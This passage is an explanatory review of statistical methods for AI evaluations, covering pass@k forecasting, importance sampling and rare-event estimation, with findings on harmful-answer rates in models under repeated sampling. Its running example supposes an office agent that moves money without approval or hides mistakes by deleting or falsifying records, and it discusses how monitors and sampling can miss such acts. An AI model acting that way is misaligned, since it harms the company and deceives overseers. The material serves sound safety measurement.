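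Kaur's correction for groups of m similar prompts divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the *design effect*. This factor arises because the variance of a group's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times a variance. Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group, with m equal to K and ρ equal to the intraclass correlation.

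The design effect applies to the variance, so standard errors grow by its square root. Miller measured this increase on three benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that assumes independence. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the test is as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

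*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows with two benchmarks that testers can use the design effect to plan an evaluation. GSM-Symbolic generates school maths problems from templates by changing names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so nine extra variants of a problem added very little information.

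The simple formula predicted that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 2.77, but the actual figure was 3.52 on problems set aside for checking. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100-template tests used up much of a small pool, so their scores varied less than predicted. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction rose to 3.49. Grouping mattered less for coding tasks from the same software project, where the correlation was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

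Standard errors that allow for groups are reliable only when there are enough groups. Qiu estimated the uncertainty in the usual way, by resampling whole groups. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. When Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results and widened the ordinary intervals to match, they contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

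*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports similar problems in simulations. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on a bell curve contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. These intervals were also too narrow for small paired comparisons and for small tests with grouped questions, even after Miller's correction for groups. Bayesian methods that modelled the pairs or groups did better, partly because the data were simulated from the kind of model those methods assumed.

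In a paired experiment, the relevant correlation is between the models' score differences on related prompts. A hard passage that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

### Thousands of checks on a few hundred agents

Grouping matters in tests of agents too, because one run can produce many results. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at Meta that watches coding agents for misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions or getting stuck in a loop. Every five steps, a language model checks the agent's record. If it finds a problem, the system sends the agent advice on correcting it.

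The system flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks without advice and 15.14% of 4,168 checks with advice. The researchers compared the two rates as if every check were independent, which gives a difference of about 4.15 standard errors and a p-value of 0.00003.

But the checks came from only 711 runs without advice and 759 with it, or about 5.5 checks per run. Results from the same run are probably correlated, since some tasks are harder than others. Each check also covers the whole record up to that point, so the system may flag the same mistake more than once. *Wink* doesn't report the correlation, so the calculation below assumes it is 0.3.

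1. The design effect is 1 + (5.5 − 1) × 0.3, or about 2.3.
2. The standard error grows by the square root of that, about 1.53.
3. The difference shrinks to 4.15/1.53, or about 2.7 standard errors.
4. The p-value rises to about 0.007, roughly 200 times the published figure.

The result would still be significant. If all runs had the same number of checks, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.78 to make the result insignificant. But some runs are much longer than others, and long runs contribute more checks that are correlated with each other. If the standard deviation of the number of checks per run equalled the mean, a correlation of 0.3 would leave a difference of only 2.1 standard errors, and a correlation above about 0.35 would make the result insignificant.

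The researchers could settle the matter by using the original data to calculate standard errors that treat each run as a group. They also ran a separate 15-day experiment that measured some outcomes per session, which avoids counting the same session several times. With advice switched on, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Both differences were statistically significant.

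## What can a few attempts per prompt say about thousands?

To estimate the office agent's average rate of unauthorised actions, the company should usually test new jobs rather than repeat old ones. But to find out which jobs can lead to an unauthorised action, it has to run each job many times. Suppose the agent moves money without approval once in every 1,000 runs of one job. A single test of that job will almost certainly miss the problem, but if 500 employees give the agent the job every day, it will move money without approval about once every two days.

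### One answer against ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a tester can miss by checking only one answer per request. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's safety training.

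Five open models, all trained to refuse such requests, answered each request once at temperature 0 and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A grading model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
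| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from five to about 230. Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, but the number of affected requests also kept rising as the models gave more answers at the same temperature.

Grading mistakes could also explain part of the increase. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never draws a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being counted. The grader was probably more accurate than that, since it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. This suggests it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. If it was equally accurate on the other models, mistakes would account for at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage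 points.

The number of attempts also affected which model looked safer. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 answers per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen did. This can happen when one model often gives harmful answers to a few requests and another rarely gives them, but to many requests. Suppose model A gives harmful answers half the time on 10 requests out of 100 and never on the rest, while model B gives them 0.1% of the time on 80 requests. Model A's average rate is 5% and model B's is 0.08%. After 10,000 attempts at each request, though, model A will almost certainly have answered 10 requests harmfully and model B all 80. Model A does more harm if each user asks once, but a persistent attacker can get harmful answers to more requests from model B.

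*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Four models that looked alike with up to three answers per prompt differed substantially with 20 to 100. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk. It does underestimate the number of prompts on which harm is possible, but its estimate of the harm rate per answer is noisier, not lower on average.

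### Pass@k

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If task i has a success rate of pᵢ, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. For harmful requests, a "success" is a harmful answer.

Pass@k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@10 is 50%. Averaging the success rates first and putting the resulting 50% into the formula would give 99.9%.

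Testers don't know the true success rates, so they have to estimate pass@k from n attempts at each task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an estimator for this. If c of the n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

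Suppose the office agent tries to rebuild the accounts five times and succeeds once, and the company wants to know pass@2. Of the 10 possible pairs of attempts, 6 contain two failures, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. A simpler method puts the observed success rate of 20% into the formula and gets 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

The simpler method underestimates pass@2 on average. If the agent's true success rate is 20%, its true pass@2 is 36%. Over many tests of five attempts each, the estimator averages exactly 36%, while the simpler method averages 32.8%. The simpler method in effect lets the same failed attempt count twice in a pair, which makes failure look more likely than it is.

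The estimator works only when k is no larger than n. For example, you can't draw a group of six from five attempts. When k equals n, each task scores 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise.

### Why the curves follow power laws

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed how far pass@k can rise by running models up to 10,000 times on each of more than 100 maths and programming problems. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Another model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But eight Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

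The gains are useful only if somebody can recognise a correct answer. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k on maths problems from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Any attempt at a maths problem counted as correct if its final answer was right, so some successes may have been lucky guesses.

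Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k often followed a *power law*, meaning it was roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. When pass@k is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved, so if b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves that share. The power law fit poorly in some cases, particularly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal maths proofs.

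A power law is surprising here, because the chance that any single task is still unsolved falls much faster with more attempts. A task with a 50% success rate remains unsolved after 9 attempts about 0.2% of the time, and after 99 attempts practically never. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the power law comes from the mix of tasks. After k attempts, most unsolved tasks have success rates below about 1/k, so how quickly the unsolved share falls depends on how many tasks have success rates close to zero.

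The simplest example is a set of tasks in which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally common. About 1/k of the tasks have success rates below 1/k, and the share still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

More generally, suppose the density of tasks with success rate p is close to C × pᵇ⁻¹ when p is small, where C is a constant. The share with success rates below 1/k is the area under this curve from 0 to 1/k, which is (C/b) × k⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unsolved share follows the same power of k, with a slightly different constant. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in pass@k implies a power law in the success rates near zero.

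The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. When other researchers tried to jailbreak several models, the share of prompts that had not yet worked followed a power law for most models but fell faster for Llama 3 8B. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so too few prompts had success rates near zero to produce a power law.

A power law can't continue forever on a fixed set of tasks. Eventually the only solvable task left unsolved is the hardest one, and the chance that it stays unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If the model can't solve some tasks at all, pass@k levels off below 100%.

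### Forecasting from a small budget

Running every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so researchers often try to predict pass@k from fewer attempts. A common method plots estimates of pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it to larger k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in this approach. The fit treats estimates for different values of k as independent and equally precise, but they come from the same attempts and vary in precision. A power law may also appear only at values of k beyond the data. On real results, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

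Their own method, the *beta-binomial* forecast, assumes that success rates on individual tasks follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

1. Testers run some attempts at each task and count the successes.
2. They find the values of α and β that make those counts most probable.
3. They calculate pass@k as 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function.

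If α and β are both 1, every success rate is equally common and the forecast is 1 − 1/(k + 1). For other values, the unsolved share falls roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵅ when k is large, so the method assumes a power law.

Kazdan and colleagues also changed how testers divide attempts among tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. This gives more attempts to the hardest tasks, which mostly determine pass@k when k is large. Their formula for an ideal allocation assumes that the success rates are known. For a forecast of pass@1,000, it gives the most attempts to tasks with a success rate of about 1 in 2,000.

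The same rule is useful when the company only wants to know which jobs can go wrong. It can drop each job after one unauthorised action and use the remaining trials on the others. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that cycling through the tasks one attempt at a time, and dropping each task once it is solved, solves the most tasks on average for a given number of independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard.

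Kazdan and colleagues tested their forecasts on existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 maths problems, programming problems and harmful prompts. They predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000, using between about one and 100 attempts per problem. Their method was the most accurate for nearly all values of k and all budgets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

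In a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total, Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method typically missed the true pass@1,000 by 17 percentage points. The beta-binomial forecast missed by 0.4 points, or 0.2 with the new allocation rule. But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the forecast's main assumption was exactly true. On the real data, the researchers found it hard to separate the allocation rule's benefit from the forecast's. The rule helps most when a few tasks are much harder than the rest, and makes little difference when most tasks are hard.

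Even with unlimited attempts, the forecast approaches the prediction of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true pass@k.

### What no number of tasks can settle

Using more tasks doesn't remove the need for an assumption about success rates. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with unlimited tasks. For any larger k, different sets of success rates can produce the same test results but different values of pass@k.

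Suppose the company tests its agent twice on each of a very large number of accounting jobs. The agent succeeds both times on a third of the jobs, once on another third and neither time on the rest. The table shows three collections of jobs that would give this result.

| | No job is impossible | A quarter are impossible | Every success rate is equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 100% on a quarter of jobs, one third on the rest | 0% on a quarter of jobs, two thirds on the rest | Spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
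| pass@1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| pass@3 | 77.8% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| pass@10 | 98.7% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| pass@1,000 | 100% | 75.0% | 99.9% |

Testing a million more jobs twice each would not show which collection the company has. A third attempt at each job would, because the share of jobs that fail all three times is 22.2%, 27.8% or 25%, depending on the collection. Fitting a beta-binomial model would give the even spread, since that is the only beta distribution that fits the counts exactly. The resulting forecast would be right if the success rates were evenly spread, but 25 points too high at k = 1,000 if a quarter of the jobs were impossible.

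The general proof uses averages of powers of p across tasks. Two attempts per task give the averages of p and p², and n attempts give the averages up to pⁿ. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, expands into terms up to pᵏ, so when k is larger than n, calculating its average requires averages that the test didn't measure.

An exception would be if two attempts per task showed that every task had exactly the same success rate, because that rate would determine pass@k for every k. The theorem also assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. On a fixed list of tasks, each task's success count gives information about its own success rate, although a few attempts still give little information about a rate near zero.

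### How wide the range can be

Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per task, treating the observed success rates as the true ones. They calculated the range of possible values for the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of 16 or 64 attempts at each of an unlimited number of such tasks.

| Tasks and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Highest divided by lowest | Possible range from 64 attempts |
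|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths), Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| CodeContests (programming), Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

The ratios can be misleading. The range with a ratio of 2,612 covers fewer than 8 percentage points, while the one with a ratio of 1.5 covers 27. The 27-point range matters more to a company that wants to know how many programming problems a model can solve. But if the "unsolved" tasks are attacks that a safeguard has to stop, a range from 0.003% to 7.6% could mean that the safeguard stops a persistent attacker on almost no prompts or on one in 13.

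The narrow ranges from 64 attempts assume an unlimited number of tasks. With a realistic number, random variation in the counts adds uncertainty. Singh and Singh give a cautious 95% interval that makes no assumption about how success rates are distributed across tasks. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, with 128 tasks and 16 attempts at each, it typically ran from almost zero to about 42% of tasks unsolved. The interval is wide partly because it uses only the number of tasks with no successes.

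The width also depends on the mix of tasks. For GSM8K, all the remaining failures came from one task that the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. It solved every other task more than 20% of the time. Counts from 64 attempts can separate one very hard task from a group of easy ones. On MATH, several hard tasks with different success rates contributed to the failures, which made the estimate less certain.

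### What is left of the forecasts

Singh and Singh don't conclude that forecasts are useless. They fitted the beta-binomial forecast to what 64 attempts per task would show and compared it with the results of the 10,000 attempts. This time they allowed that tasks with no successes might have small success rates above zero, so the unsolved shares differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Tasks and model | Estimate of the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Beta-binomial forecast |
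|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

The forecasts were fairly good when measured in percentage points, with a largest error of about 4 points. But the GSM8K forecast of the share of unsolved tasks was about 200 times too low. Kazdan and colleagues judged forecasts by their squared error in pass@k, which is tiny here because the forecast and actual values are both above 99.7%. The forecast is still badly wrong for anyone who cares about the few remaining failures.

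Even 10,000 attempts per task don't settle how accurate the forecast was, because 87 of the 140 CodeContests tasks had no successes. If the success rates on those 87 are exactly zero, 71.3% of all tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, and the forecast was only 1 point too high. If some of the rates are slightly above zero, fewer tasks remain unsolved, and the forecast was about 4 points too high.

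Singh and Singh recommend that researchers report estimates up to k = n separately from forecasts, and state the range of values that the data allow without assumptions about the shape of the success rates. If a forecast is accurate on attempts held back from the fitting, that is evidence that its assumptions work for similar data, but it doesn't show that the assumed shape is correct at rates too low to have been measured.

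Yang (2026) directly tested such forecasts in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Yang trained five versions of a small maths model, four by reinforcement learning and one on worked solutions, and compared each with the original on 3,000 new problems. Yang fitted a flexible statistical model to 256 attempts per problem, used it to predict how the differences in pass@k would change up to k = 4,096, and recorded the predictions before measuring the results.

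The forecasts were good near 256 attempts. The versions trained by reinforcement learning led the original on the first attempt but fell behind it after 178 to 234 attempts, compared with forecasts of 196 to 321. At 4,096 attempts, the true differences lay within the forecasts' 90% intervals, but these were about 6 percentage points wide, roughly ten times the size of the differences. The version trained on worked solutions was forecast to be 0.3 points behind the original but was 0.8 points ahead. One of the other versions was 0.3 points behind, despite a forecast of 1.2 points ahead.

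You can't distinguish one very low success rate from another with 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and one that solves it 0.001% of the time has a more than 99% chance. Over 4,096 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower.

Testers who need to know what happens over thousands of attempts can save effort by sampling in two stages. Yang ran all 3,000 problems 256 times, then ran only the 700 hardest another 4,096 times. This took about 3.6 million attempts per model instead of the 12.3 million needed to run every problem 4,096 times. Yang assumed that each model would solve all of the other 2,300 problems within 4,096 attempts, which introduced an error of less than 0.002 percentage points.

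## How can very rare behaviour be measured without millions of trials?

Suppose that on one particular job, the office agent covers up a mistake once in every 10,000 runs on average. If the company runs that job 10,000 times, it has a 37% chance of seeing no cover-ups and a 26% chance of seeing at least two, so the measured rate could easily be zero or at least double the true rate.

The *relative error* of a measured rate is its standard error divided by the true rate p. With n trials, it is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of cases, the relative error depends only on how many cases the company can expect to see. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 cases, or 100/p trials. That is a million trials at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 100 million at a rate of 1 in a million. Even then, the 95% interval would extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

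The agent would behave normally in almost all of these runs. Some methods devote less effort to normal behaviour, but they can fail in ways that plain sampling does not.

### Sampling from an altered model

*Importance sampling* collects cases from an altered model, in which the behaviour is common, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. The correction is possible because a language model gives every output a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the altered one.

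1. Testers make an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour often.
2. They collect n outputs from the altered model.
3. A grader marks each output as showing the behaviour or not.
4. Each output that shows the behaviour gets a weight of P(x)/Q(x), and every other output counts as zero.
5. The estimated rate is the sum of the weights divided by n.

The estimate is correct on average. Output x makes up a share Q(x) of the samples and has a weight of P(x)/Q(x), so its average contribution is Q(x) × P(x)/Q(x), or P(x). Summing these contributions over all outputs that show the behaviour gives the behaviour's rate in the original model. This requires the altered model to be able to produce every such output that the original can.

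Suppose the office agent can cover up a mistake in only two ways.

| | Probability, original agent | Probability, altered agent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a record | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Falsifies a record | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Neither | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Counts as zero |

If 500 runs of the altered agent contain 245 cover-ups, the estimate is 245 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.98 in 10,000. The relative error is about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

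### Results on real models

In practice, the savings are much smaller because the weights vary between outputs. Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five open models that they had sampled 10,000 times per request. They made each model refuse less often by altering its internal calculations as it wrote, without retraining it.

They could also keep the altered model close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities at each token, or by returning to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Tokens generated by the original model have the same probability in the ratio's numerator and denominator, so they don't affect the weight. They ran a search on a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

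The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare. It could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. The researchers also used it to measure how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions.

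Accuracy at rates near 1 in 10,000 is hard to check because the reference figures came from only 10,000 samples per request. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out requests that produced no harmful answers in those 10,000 samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would be left out 37% of the time, and otherwise its reference rate would average about 1.6 in 10,000.

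Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could test many more prompts. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model, and found that rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Plain sampling supported the general finding. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a subset of the original requests and to 61% of their most dangerous rewordings.

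### When the weights fail

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose the original agent covers up mistakes by falsifying records in 0.8 of every 10,000 runs and by deleting them in 0.2 of every 10,000. The altered agent falsifies records in only 0.1% of runs but deletes them in 49.9%.

The altered agent has a 61% chance of never falsifying a record in 500 runs. If it never does, the estimate is about 0.2 in 10,000, a fifth of the true rate. If it falsifies one record, that run has a weight of 0.08, and the estimate jumps to about 1.8 in 10,000. The low estimates are also hard to recognise, because when no falsified record appears, all the cover-ups have the same weight, so the usual formula gives a relative error of less than 5%.

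*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. Making the altered model misbehave more often doesn't necessarily solve it. Angell and colleagues found that a stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but also a larger mismatch with the original model, which made the weights noisier.

Long outputs also make the weights noisier, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9, whether or not the output shows the behaviour. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight grows by 1% with every token. After 100 tokens, testers need about 2.7 times as many samples as they would if all the weights were equal, and after 1,000 tokens they need about 21,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't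 reason at length first, but an office agent may write thousands of tokens in one job.

Importance sampling can also fail because nobody can find an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) faced this problem in a simpler setting in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave random inputs to three very small language models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Using about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input, they measured true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

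Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the model produce a particular rare token, with methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually the more accurate. Unlike extrapolation, though, it can't give a useful estimate unless the search finds an input that produces the token.

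Yang and colleagues need no examples of the behaviour because they train a copy of the model towards it, using a separate signal that rewards partial progress. They tested more than 300 events on two models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events where certain tokens appeared, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training.

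The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in a million, but not to detect a doubling of the probability.

### Sampling in stages

Another approach is to break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of outputs show an early sign of trouble, a tenth of those show a more serious one, and so on for four stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Testers can estimate the fraction at each stage from a modest number of samples, provided they can keep producing new samples that have reached each stage.

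*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that doesn't need an altered model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. The resulting answers in each group share that group's total weight, so the final estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

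They compared this with their own run of Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B. Each method produced 1,024 answers in each of five runs. The table shows how far the average of the five runs was from a reference rate based on 10,000 plain samples. The last column gives the standard error that plain sampling would have with the same number of answers.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method | Standard error, plain sampling |
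|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

Neither method clearly improves on plain sampling here, probably because the behaviour wasn't rare enough. The altered model also hardly differed from the original, with 2.3% of its answers to the disinformation request being harmful, compared with 2.6% for the original. The results are therefore a poor test of importance sampling with a well-chosen altered model, but they show that using a badly chosen one can be worse than plain sampling.

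Importance sampling also requires enough access to alter the model and calculate the probability of each output under both the original and the altered version. A developer can do this with its own models, but outside testers of a closed model usually can't.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only prompts and responses to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. They generate artificial prompts at random and score how severe each response is. They then make small changes to the prompts that produced the most severe responses, raise the severity threshold and repeat. With as few as 200 runs, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would produce excessively long answers.

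Eshra and colleagues' method works in stages, so it needs a severity score that rises gradually. Length is a natural score, but it is harder to score how close an agent came to covering up a mistake. The rates also apply only to the artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test, and some may be much more likely to produce harmful behaviour than any prompt in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use a small sample of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour) in a much larger set. For a test of 1,000 prompts, the method works as follows.

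1. Testers measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of the prompts scored at least that high. The share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next and so on.
4. They plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line.
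5. They extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, so it forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

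Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 0.01% at a share of 1 in 100 and 0.1% at a share of 1 in 1,000. The score rises by 0.288 over that range. Adding another 0.288 for each further factor of ten gives an elicitation probability of 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with machine-written prompts that tried to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics from Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

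The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling, but this leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was then a factor of about 1.5, for forecasts of up to 10,000 prompts.

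The paper lists several limits. A line fitted to ten prompts depends heavily on which prompts were in the test, and a small test may not reach the region where the straight line applies. The forecasts have no error bars. They extend to at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test contained, and they assume that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would break that assumption.

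Importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so almost every request in the 70% was a rewording of one already in the test. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would probably be harder.

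### Comparing two rare rates

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version of its agent covers up mistakes twice as often as the old one. If the old version does so in 1 in 10,000 trials, plain sampling would take about 235,000 trials of each version. If importance sampling reduced that by a factor of 10 to 20, as it did for Angell and colleagues, 12,000 to 24,000 trials of each would be enough.

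That saving applies to a fixed set of jobs, because importance sampling reduces only the randomness within each job. Both arms must use the same wording of each job, since rewording alone can change a rate far more than most interventions do. Each arm also needs its own weights, with P(x) calculated from the version of the agent tested in that arm, including its instructions and temperature.

The hardest condition to meet is that the altered agent must misbehave in all the main ways that the two versions do. For example, the intervention might leave the total rate at 1 in 10,000 but change how the agent hides what it did.

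| | Old agent | New agent | Altered agent used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a record | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 49.9% |
| Falsifies a record | 0.2 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Usual estimate of the total, if no falsified record appears | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | |

With 500 runs per arm, there is a 37% chance that neither arm produces a falsified record. The company would then conclude that cover-ups had fallen by 75%, and the error bars would be far too narrow to make it doubt that result.

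The error in the new agent's estimate might do no harm on its own. If the company only wanted to know whether cover-ups were rarer than 1 in 1,000, it would get the right answer from an estimate of either 0.2 in 10,000 or 1 in 10,000. But in a comparison, the same error looks like a large effect of the intervention.

An error that affects both arms in the same proportion is less serious. If the altered agent missed a fifth of the cover-ups in each arm, the ratio of the two rates would still be right, and the difference between them would be only a fifth too small. But an intervention that changes how often an agent misbehaves may well also change the way it misbehaves, in which case the altered agent could miss a different share of the cover-ups in each arm.

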